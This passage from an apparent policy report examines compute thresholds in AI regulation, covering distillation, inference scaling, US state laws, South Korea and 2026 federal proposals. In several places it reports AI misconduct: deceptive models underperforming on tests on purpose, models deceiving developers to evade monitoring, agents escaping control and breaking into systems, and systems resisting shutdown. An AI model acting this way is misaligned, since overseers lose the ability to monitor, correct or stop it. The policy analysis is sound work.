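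One remedy would be to add the teacher's compute to the student's, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends. It cites the Commission in support, though the Commission's later guidelines exclude the teacher's compute. Counting it would close a loophole, but would also put every student of a frontier model above the threshold, however weak the student was. A company that trained its student on answers from a rival's public service might also not know how much compute the rival had used.

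Greater efficiency and distillation mainly make it harder to find models that people could misuse. Frontier developers use the same methods and generally have more compute, so a regulator looking for the largest training runs will still find most of these developers. The threshold misses cheaper copies, which more people can make and share.

### Compute after pre-training

Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute, on the assumption that fine-tuning adds little, at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. Reinforcement learning has made that advice less reliable. In this form of post-training, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's score on a hard mathematics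 test rose with the amount of compute used for reinforcement learning.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cited reports from unnamed employees that the leading laboratories had gained little by scaling pre-training far beyond GPT-4, perhaps because they were running out of good text. Ord left open whether this scaling had stopped or only slowed. Caputo (2025) saw serious consequences for regulations that depend on it continuing.

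A law can count the compute used for reinforcement learning toward its threshold, as the AI Act does. But the total then combines operations that may add very different amounts of capability. The scaling laws that made compute a plausible proxy describe pre-training, and Heim and Koessler saw no comparable evidence for the combined total.

Compute spent when a model answers a question, known as inference compute, is harder to fit into the law. A developer can have the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or generate many answers and pick the best. The trained weights stay the same, and so does the training total, however well the model performs. Ord offers a rule of thumb:

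effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations and then gives it 10,000 times the usual compute per task. Under the rule, four orders of magnitude of inference count as 2.8 of pre-training, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations. (Ord's own example gives 10^27.) A model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 would need about 130 times the usual inference to match one trained with 10^26. The evidence behind the rule is loose. An order of magnitude of inference could be worth between half an order and a full order of pre-training, so the factor for V3 could be anywhere from 30 to about 900.

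In practice, many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference does not help. In early 2025, Ord thought developers were raising these plateaus quickly. OpenAI had demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times the compute used by the small reasoning model o1-mini. He suggested that the company's deep research system, built on o3, might already outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations while technically remaining below that threshold.

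If so, Heim and Koessler underestimated the problem. Their survey of models ended in July 2024, before OpenAI announced o1. They expected post-training techniques and clever prompting to be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, but not to let a model skip several generations. They suggested a safety margin of about a factor of ten, but by Ord's rule, 10,000 times the inference is worth about 630 times the training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists inference among the things current thresholds do not capture.

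Extra inference affects both aims of a threshold. It helps most with long tasks and with tasks whose answers the model can check. A hacker can test an attack by running it, while someone designing a pathogen would need a laboratory, so extra inference probably helps more with cyberattacks than with biology. Extra inference is also expensive for criminals. If every task takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, and Ord expects open models to become less dangerous if they need this much inference. A frontier developer already has the chips, so it could run a model below the threshold at a much higher level on a few important problems inside the company, and the training total would not reflect this.

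Ord sees serious difficulties in counting inference as well. A threshold that included it would depend on how people use a model, but thresholds were meant to identify dangerous models in advance. As a compromise, he suggests that the law could cover models pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also those above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if the developer had trained them to use large amounts of inference. This would be more complicated, and officials would have to judge what counts as such training.

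Thresholds are more likely to remain useful if developers feed the results of inference back into training. DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Its network suggested moves, and a search program ran the network thousands of times to look ahead before each move. After the system had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the network to predict, without searching, the moves that the search had chosen, which made the next round of search stronger. Language-model developers could likewise have a model think for a long time, keep its best answers and train the next model on them. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, so a large programme of this kind would count towards the European total. Ord warns that repeated rounds might lead to explosive growth in capability, which would happen inside the company before any release.

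### Training spread over several sites

A developer can also train one model across several data centres, which exchange updates to the weights during training. This is harder than training in one building because signals take longer to travel between distant sites. According to Hyperdimensional, large AI companies want to do it because a single site may not have enough electricity. Universities want to pool their few chips, and Chinese developers are interested because of American export controls.

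Decentralised training splits a run across several sites without reducing the number of operations. A model trained with 10^26 operations in four places has still used 10^26, and its developer has the same duties. But splitting a run makes it easier to hide. Suppose cloud companies must identify only customers who buy enough compute to train a model above the threshold. A customer who divides the run equally among four companies buys 2.5 × 10^25 operations from each, and no company has to identify the customer.

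Ball did not expect OpenAI or its main rivals to hide their training runs, and he thought it uncertain that anyone could train a model across data centres with different owners. The Commerce Department's proposed 2024 reporting rule had dropped the condition that a cluster's machines be in one data centre. That change might have extended the rule to a company that linked its own sites, but it would have helped less against a customer who rented from several owners. Decentralised training therefore does little harm to a law that relies on honest reports from well-known companies, but much more to one meant to expose a secret project.

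### A threshold that covers too many models

A growing number of ordinary models exceed a fixed threshold, while some capable ones stay below it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many will exceed it. They started with the world's total AI compute and estimated its annual growth from two sources. One implied 3.4-fold growth and the other 6.3-fold, and they gave the lower figure three times the weight, for an average of about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

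Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90 percent of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and they assumed that the pattern of 2017 to 2023 would continue. They also had to guess how much of the total the single largest run would take, and allowed for anything from roughly 5 to 50 percent. Running the calculation 1,000 times with different values gave these medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

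| By the end of | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every historical count fell within their intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is a weak test because they built the model with data from those same years. The 2024 result is a slightly better test. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to match the record.

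By mid-April 2025, Epoch AI had counted 30 models above 10^25, six released in the previous two months. At three a month, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, within the forecast interval. Two models were also above 10^26, and one more would have reached the lower end of the forecast for that threshold. Bertuzzi's April 2026 report that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 also fits the forecast, though it was an expectation rather than a count.

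These are not forecasts of how many models the law will cover. That number could be lower, because some Chinese models are never available in Europe and image generators may not count as general-purpose, or higher, because companies that modify existing models may have duties of their own.

The growing number of models above the threshold is mostly a problem for a regulator trying to identify frontier models. With more than 100 models above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold no longer singles out the few that deserve expert staff's limited time. The growth is less of a problem for a regulator trying to identify models that could be misused, provided that models above the threshold are in fact dangerous. Kumar and Manning suggest either lighter duties for the less risky models and more staff to supervise them, or a narrower scope.

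### Relative and developer-based triggers

One way to narrow the scope is to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, as Erben and colleagues suggested to the Commission. Kumar and Manning describe a similar rule, in which the regulator looks up the largest model every three months. They forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 6 to 35. The median is within the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues wanted to cover.

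A relative threshold would capture frontier models, as long as the regulator knows about the largest training run, but it could miss other models that can be misused. If one company trained a model with 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^26. Other developers could then release new models trained with twice the compute of Llama 3.1 and have no special duties.

Hooker proposes examining the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60 percent of median income and so moves with wages. But a relative poverty line identifies people who have much less than others, whether or not they have enough to eat. Similarly, the ranking would select 5 to 10 percent of models even in a year when none is dangerous, and it could miss dangerous models that rank below the cutoff if there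 are many. The number of models to examine would also grow with the number released.

Her index would serve the misuse aim better if it included tests for the specific dangers that worry governments, such as help with biological weapons. Such tests may suit a rule about release, but they come too late for a danger that arises during training. Heim and Koessler also warned that developers, or deceptive models themselves, could deliberately do badly on them. They considered effective compute, which adjusts compute for improvements in efficiency, but advised regulators against using it for now because researchers don't agree on which performance measure to base the adjustment on.

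*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. Whether a company is covered might depend on its revenue or its spending on AI research. Ball co-wrote the proposal before he joined the White House's science office.

In his earlier newsletter article, Ball said the basic aim of Biden's threshold was to "make sure OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, and Meta talk to the federal government". If that was the aim, compute was a roundabout way of picking out four companies. Caputo likewise treats compute as a way to direct regulation at large firms. A law based on the developer's size could do this without counting operations, and a company could not escape it by distilling a model, using more compute for inference or dividing a training run among several sites.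 Legislators could also write such a law to cover models that a company uses only internally. These features make it a promising approach to loss of control at the frontier.

The difficulty is deciding how large a developer must be for the law to apply. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* puts the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.5 million, so a threshold based on the cost of one training run would have to be very low to cover it. The company's whole research budget would be a better measure because it includes staff and failed experiments, but a small developer that builds on other people's published work might still stay below any reasonable figure. Legislators could combine a compute threshold with a test of developer size, as California has done using revenue, but a law that requires both still exempts a large company whose model stays below the compute threshold.

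Developer-based triggers are weakest against misuse. An open model from a small company can be as useful to a criminal as one from a large company, and once its weights are public, the developer's size has little effect on who uses it. A regulator would have to test what models can do, whoever made them, to find the ones useful to criminals.

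## Thresholds in US state laws and in South Korea, 2024 to 2026

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models that combines a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a test of the developer's revenue. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, combined compute with the cost of training instead. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, partly because of how it selected models.

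### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, and the legislature passed it in August 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer would estimate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing when training began. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would also have a developer's duties.

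Because a model had to meet both conditions, the cost test could matter more than the compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's rough price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26, so a training run only slightly above 10^26 would have been exempt. As computing got cheaper, larger runs would have been exempt too. A state agency was to update the compute figures every year from 2027, but it had no power over the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation. Even if it had lowered the compute threshold to 10^23, as Biden had for biological models, models that cost less than $100 million would have remained exempt.

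The bill was meant to prevent four kinds of "critical harms". The first was mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third was harm on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A model that had escaped its operators' control could cause this third kind of harm, although the definition did not use those words. The fourth was other harms of comparable severity.

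Besides reporting, developers would have had to take several steps before training began: protect the model against intruders, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut down both the model and its training. If there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause a critical harm, they could not have released it, and could have used it only for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year, and cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

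The legislature's findings in Wiener's bill mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but many of the bill's duties would also have helped against loss of control. For example, developers would have had to report a model that acted without a user's request, if this increased the risk of a critical harm. The four US senators who proposed licences in 2024 had also argued from misuse, but they limited the examiners to four kinds of threat, while Wiener's bill included broad powers.

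### Why Newsom objected to the threshold

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, contrasted regulating models by their cost and number of computations with evaluating their actual risks. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology". He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

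He also thought the bill was too strict on large models. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" without considering whether anyone used the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

The misuse argument left the bill open to the first of these objections. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes the bill's purpose as preventing models with certain levels of compute from being used for harms such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. An opponent can then fairly ask whether a cheaper model could help with the same attack. The Biden administration had already answered yes for biology by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for specialised models. SB 1047 had no such threshold, and its cost test ruled one out.

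Wiener had defended the triggers by stressing that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, which would exempt most smaller start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). This was a good answer to people worried about the burden on small companies, but it didn't show that the bill covered the dangerous models. Someone mainly worried about loss of control could have answered Newsom better with Heim and Koessler's case for testing the largest models first.

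However, the threshold probably wasn't the main reason for the veto. Gluck reports that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, strongly opposed the bill, and Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Exactly a year later, he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which had the same threshold of 10^26 operations but much lighter duties, so he was evidently willing to accept the threshold when it triggered fewer obligations.

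### From training cost to revenue

After the veto, Newsom commissioned several academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, to analyze the risks and capabilities of leading models. The legislature cites their report in SB 53. The legislature also acknowledges Newsom's point about small models, finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

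SB 53 replaced the training-cost threshold with one based on the developer's revenue. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) added a $100 million revenue threshold to the existing compute threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The legislature later raised the figure to $500 million. In a September analysis, the committee explained that developers earning less than this would only have to publish a simpler report.

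The final text of California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained one or started to. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same figures and nearly the same wording.

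All three laws count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The model is therefore covered, although neither stage alone would have crossed the 10^26 threshold. The definitions do not mention compute used to generate training data or to train a teacher model, so a company could distil a capable model that stays below the threshold.

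New York's legislators had tried to close that gap. The original bill on the New York State Senate's website also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled version cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. The amended definition, which matches California's, omits this clause.

The laws are also lenient toward people who modify someone else's model. A start-up might download an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tune it with another 10^23. The result is still a frontier model, because its total includes the original training run. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold, so the start-up probably has no duties. The wording in Illinois is slightly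 less clear. If the start-up removes the model's safeguards, the state can do little about it under these laws, whereas SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care over many modified copies.

### Four invented developers

This table shows the effect of the revenue test on invented companies. "Large" and "small" describe the training run, and "rich" and "poor" describe revenue.

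| Developer | Training compute | Annual revenue | Duties if compute alone decided | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and rich | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Full | Full |
| Large and poor | 3 × 10^26 | $50 million | Full | Basic |
| Small and rich | 5 × 10^25 | $20 billion | None | None |
| Small and poor | 5 × 10^25 | $50 million | None | None |

The revenue test affects only developers that train models above the compute threshold but have low revenue, and it lightens their duties. It doesn't bring in high-revenue developers whose models fall below the threshold. Covering them would require a law based on company size instead of training compute, as Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. The smaller, specialised models that Newsom mentioned are exempt whoever makes them.

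A laboratory that trains large models can raise billions of dollars from investors and still have only the lighter duties if it has nothing to sell, because the laws count revenue, not funding. A company whose sales are growing quickly also keeps the lighter duties until the year after its annual revenue passes $500 million. A subsidiary with little revenue of its own does not qualify for them if its parent company earns more than that, because the laws also count affiliates' revenue.

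Exempting such a laboratory from the full duties makes some sense if the concern is misuse, because a company with few customers gives few people access to its model, unless it publishes the weights. The exemption makes much less sense if the concern is loss of control, which can begin inside a company with no customers, and that company would be exempt from the duties that deal with internal use.

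### What the duties are

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models and decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy or use extensively inside the company. Its reports on new models must summarise its risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

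All three laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

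The developer must explain in its framework how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The state laws are clearer on this than the EU's AI Act, whose application to models that never reach the market is uncertain. But a large frontier developer mostly decides for itself which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them, and the state can then penalise it for breaking the rules it has set itself. In California the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that has to pay it. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first serious violation would have been 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or at least $10 million.

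In California and New York, these civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The developer in the table with high compute but low revenue would break the law if it failed to report an incident, but it would not risk a fine.

The legislature also narrowed the list of reportable incidents. SB 1047 would have required a report when a model's weights escaped and this increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, theft of the weights or loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception is reportable without injury if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state might therefore have no record of a model that escaped its developer's systems through an ordinary software fault and injured no one.

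### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, having already agreed on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". By April 2026 she had signed an amendment that brought the Act close to California's. It replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with the $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

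Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. These are the main differences among the three laws:

| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting an incident | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Large developers register with the state and pay for supervision |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Annual independent audits of large developers |

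All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Under the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The developer must name its owners, give three contacts who can answer officials' questions, and renew the statement every two years. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will handle the filings, and the developers will share its costs. This condition is much weaker than a licence, because the developer must identify itself but need not show that its model is safe. But officials will have a list of the companies they supervise, which neither the Commerce Department's survey nor SB 53 gave the public or the states.

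Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. California's legislature had included audits in the bill that Newsom vetoed. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must be given access to unredacted documents. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

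Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have effectively created a national standard, because frontier developers will operate in all of them. Congress could still override this standard, and SB 53 gives way to federal law. For now, the threshold from Biden's revoked order helps determine who has duties in three large states. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, the threshold also covers many more models than it did under Biden.

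California's compute threshold will be hard to change because the legislature would have to pass a new law. SB 1047, by contrast, would have let an agency change the compute figures by regulation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only advise. It must prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, two of the qualities that first drew policy researchers to compute.

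### Enforcement in California

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but outsiders can learn little about incidents from the state. The law exempts incident reports, employees' reports and assessments of internal use from public-records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, doesn't have to publish its first report on them until 1 January 2027, and that report will contain only anonymised, combined information. New York's first such report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

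The law also gives officials little help in finding a company that hides an incident. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". The advocacy group was arguing against making SB 53 the national rule, so it had a reason to stress the law's weaknesses. But its prediction fits the text, which requires neither registration nor an outside audit. This makes the protections for employees more important, because employees may be the state's best source of information.

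### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The science ministry's notice for the decree treats systems trained with at least 10^26 operations as "high-performance AI", according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Officials had considered foreign rules, including the American figure. The system's operation must also potentially pose systemic risk, according to ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, and Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes further risk-based criteria in a draft notice. Companies above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and monitor and respond to safety incidents, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South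 Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*.

The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports that critics of the draft decree thought these safety duties would apply to too few systems. Industry complained that the rules would make it less competitive. Some models had probably met the compute condition by the time the Act took effect, since Epoch AI had counted two above 10^26 by April 2025. But they may not have had duties in South Korea on the first day, because each would also have had to meet the risk criteria.

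## Federal action and the turn to loss of control, 2025 to 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, five months after California's law on frontier models took effect. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute threshold, whereas President Biden had told companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump told officials to measure how good AI models are at hacking, and invited developers to submit their models before release.

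### A voluntary scheme for models that can hack

The order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to settle how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials.

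Developers may then ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They may also help choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure before everyone else gets the model. Under the order, nothing in this scheme authorises a mandatory licence or any other requirement for government permission to develop or release a model.

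Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order in May. He called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected, and told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The signed text contains no 10^26 threshold and no duty to report, so the order is not a mandatory scheme triggered by compute.

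Unlike a compute threshold, a test of hacking ability could identify a dangerous model distilled from a larger one, and it would exempt a huge model that was poor at hacking. But a developer can calculate training compute in advance, whereas it must ask officials whether a model crosses a classified hacking threshold. Officials would also struggle to spot a company that never asks, because the size of a data centre doesn't reveal how well a model breaks into networks.

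The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The order also provides no new money. For example, it directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but the department had not specifically requested funds for one.

The criteria are narrow in subject. A model could excel at designing pathogens or deceiving its operators and never become a covered frontier model, although Biden's order had listed both dangers. The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, which assumes a person is behind the attack. Because the 30 days come before release to outside partners, the order doesn't deal with what a model does inside the company. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing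 shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security. Three days after the order, Trump did ask for AI that is "steerable, and controllable" in a separate memorandum, but only for systems that national security agencies adopt.

In June the administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Congressional Research Service, which connects a suspension with a model's cyber capabilities, suggests that Congress consider how such action affects companies' willingness to comply with the order. A developer might reasonably hesitate to volunteer a model for tests if a bad result could take it off the market, or it might volunteer in the hope of avoiding a surprise suspension.

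### Five proposals in Congress

Congress could create the mandatory duties that Trump's order avoids. None of the following proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Trigger | Main dangers | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley–Blumenthal) | More than 10^26 operations in training | Loss of control, scheming, weapons, attacks on infrastructure, harm to civil liberties and competition | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
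| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Security risks of frontier models | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer of a frontier model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in June 2026; a co-author is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Training cost above $100 million, plus a revenue test | Catastrophic incidents caused by AI systems | Not passed; its sponsor plans to push for it |
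| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders–Casar) | A list of capabilities | AI that people cannot control | Introduced in both houses in September 2026, not passed |

Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal led the Senate subcommittee that heard Amodei's warning about biological attacks in 2023. Their bill keeps Biden's compute threshold but covers many more dangers. Developers above the threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. They would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and violators would face daily fines. The department would test for "scheming behavior", in which a model pursues hidden aims, and for weaponisation by foreign adversaries.

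The senators also made the threshold hard to change. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This would stop an administration from weakening the threshold on its own, but it would also stop an expert agency from correcting the threshold without Congress, even if test results showed it was wrong.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would use the same two figures as California, New York and Illinois, so it would treat small models and laboratories with little revenue the same way those states do. The Congressional Research Service describes the draft as covering transparency, assessment and security testing.

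Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Biden's order had no such power, the four senators' 2024 licensing plan applied its decisive check at release, and the EU's power depends largely on whether a model has reached the market. The bill would also require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it with Democrat Lori Trahan as co-author, and it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November.

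Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. That is late, but companies would already have the means to comply. The bill's cost test, like the one in SB 1047, would exempt larger training runs as computing got cheaper. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat in November 2026 and has proposed federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

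Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the capabilities in their definition of superintelligence include speeding up AI research, getting into secured digital or physical systems without authorisation, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. A developer couldn't avoid the ban by using less compute. The ban's scope depends on whether a system must have every listed capability. If one is enough, the ban might cover models already in use, because by September 2026 some AI agents had gained unauthorised access to secured systems. If all are required, officials may be able to confirm that a system qualifies only when it is already resisting shutdown.

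The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027, while Trump remains president. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan may advance a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors with little human involvement.

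### Loss of control moves up the list

In mid-2026, AI agents that had escaped their developers' control accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. According to CNA, the disclosure of these incidents made AI security a hot topic in Washington. Until then, most officials who talked about AI and hacking had described a criminal or a hostile state giving the instructions, but the incidents showed that a developer's own software could carry out an attack during a test.

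The proposals that followed put more emphasis on control. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to report loss of control over autonomous agents and unsafe recursive self-improvement. Representative Josh Gottheimer proposed a Stop Rogue AI Act, with federal standards for how organisations use agents securely. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Trahan's additions to the FRONTIER Act also concern recursive self-improvement, which takes place inside a company and could be dangerous even if no customer misused the model.

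Amodei's emphasis changed too. In 2023 he had told senators that biological weapons were a nearer danger than loss of control. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists losing control of AI systems first among the risks, followed by misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and then economic disruption. CNA reports that he fears a group of agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to 12 months. Whether or not that forecast is realistic, it means he no longer had reason to rank loss of control last as a remote risk.

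The incidents probably accelerated this change, but they didn't start it. Hawley and Blumenthal had included loss of control a year earlier, and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, before most of the disclosures. Misuse also remained part of the argument. An agent that hacks a company on its own initiative is both a control problem and a cybersecurity problem, and some legislators treated it mainly as a cybersecurity problem. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would let victims of such hacking hold the agent's developer or operator liable. That could make developers more careful, but only because they could be sued after the damage was done.

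### The quarrel over a line at 10^25

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. It would make developers test frontier models, publish their findings and admit independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce.

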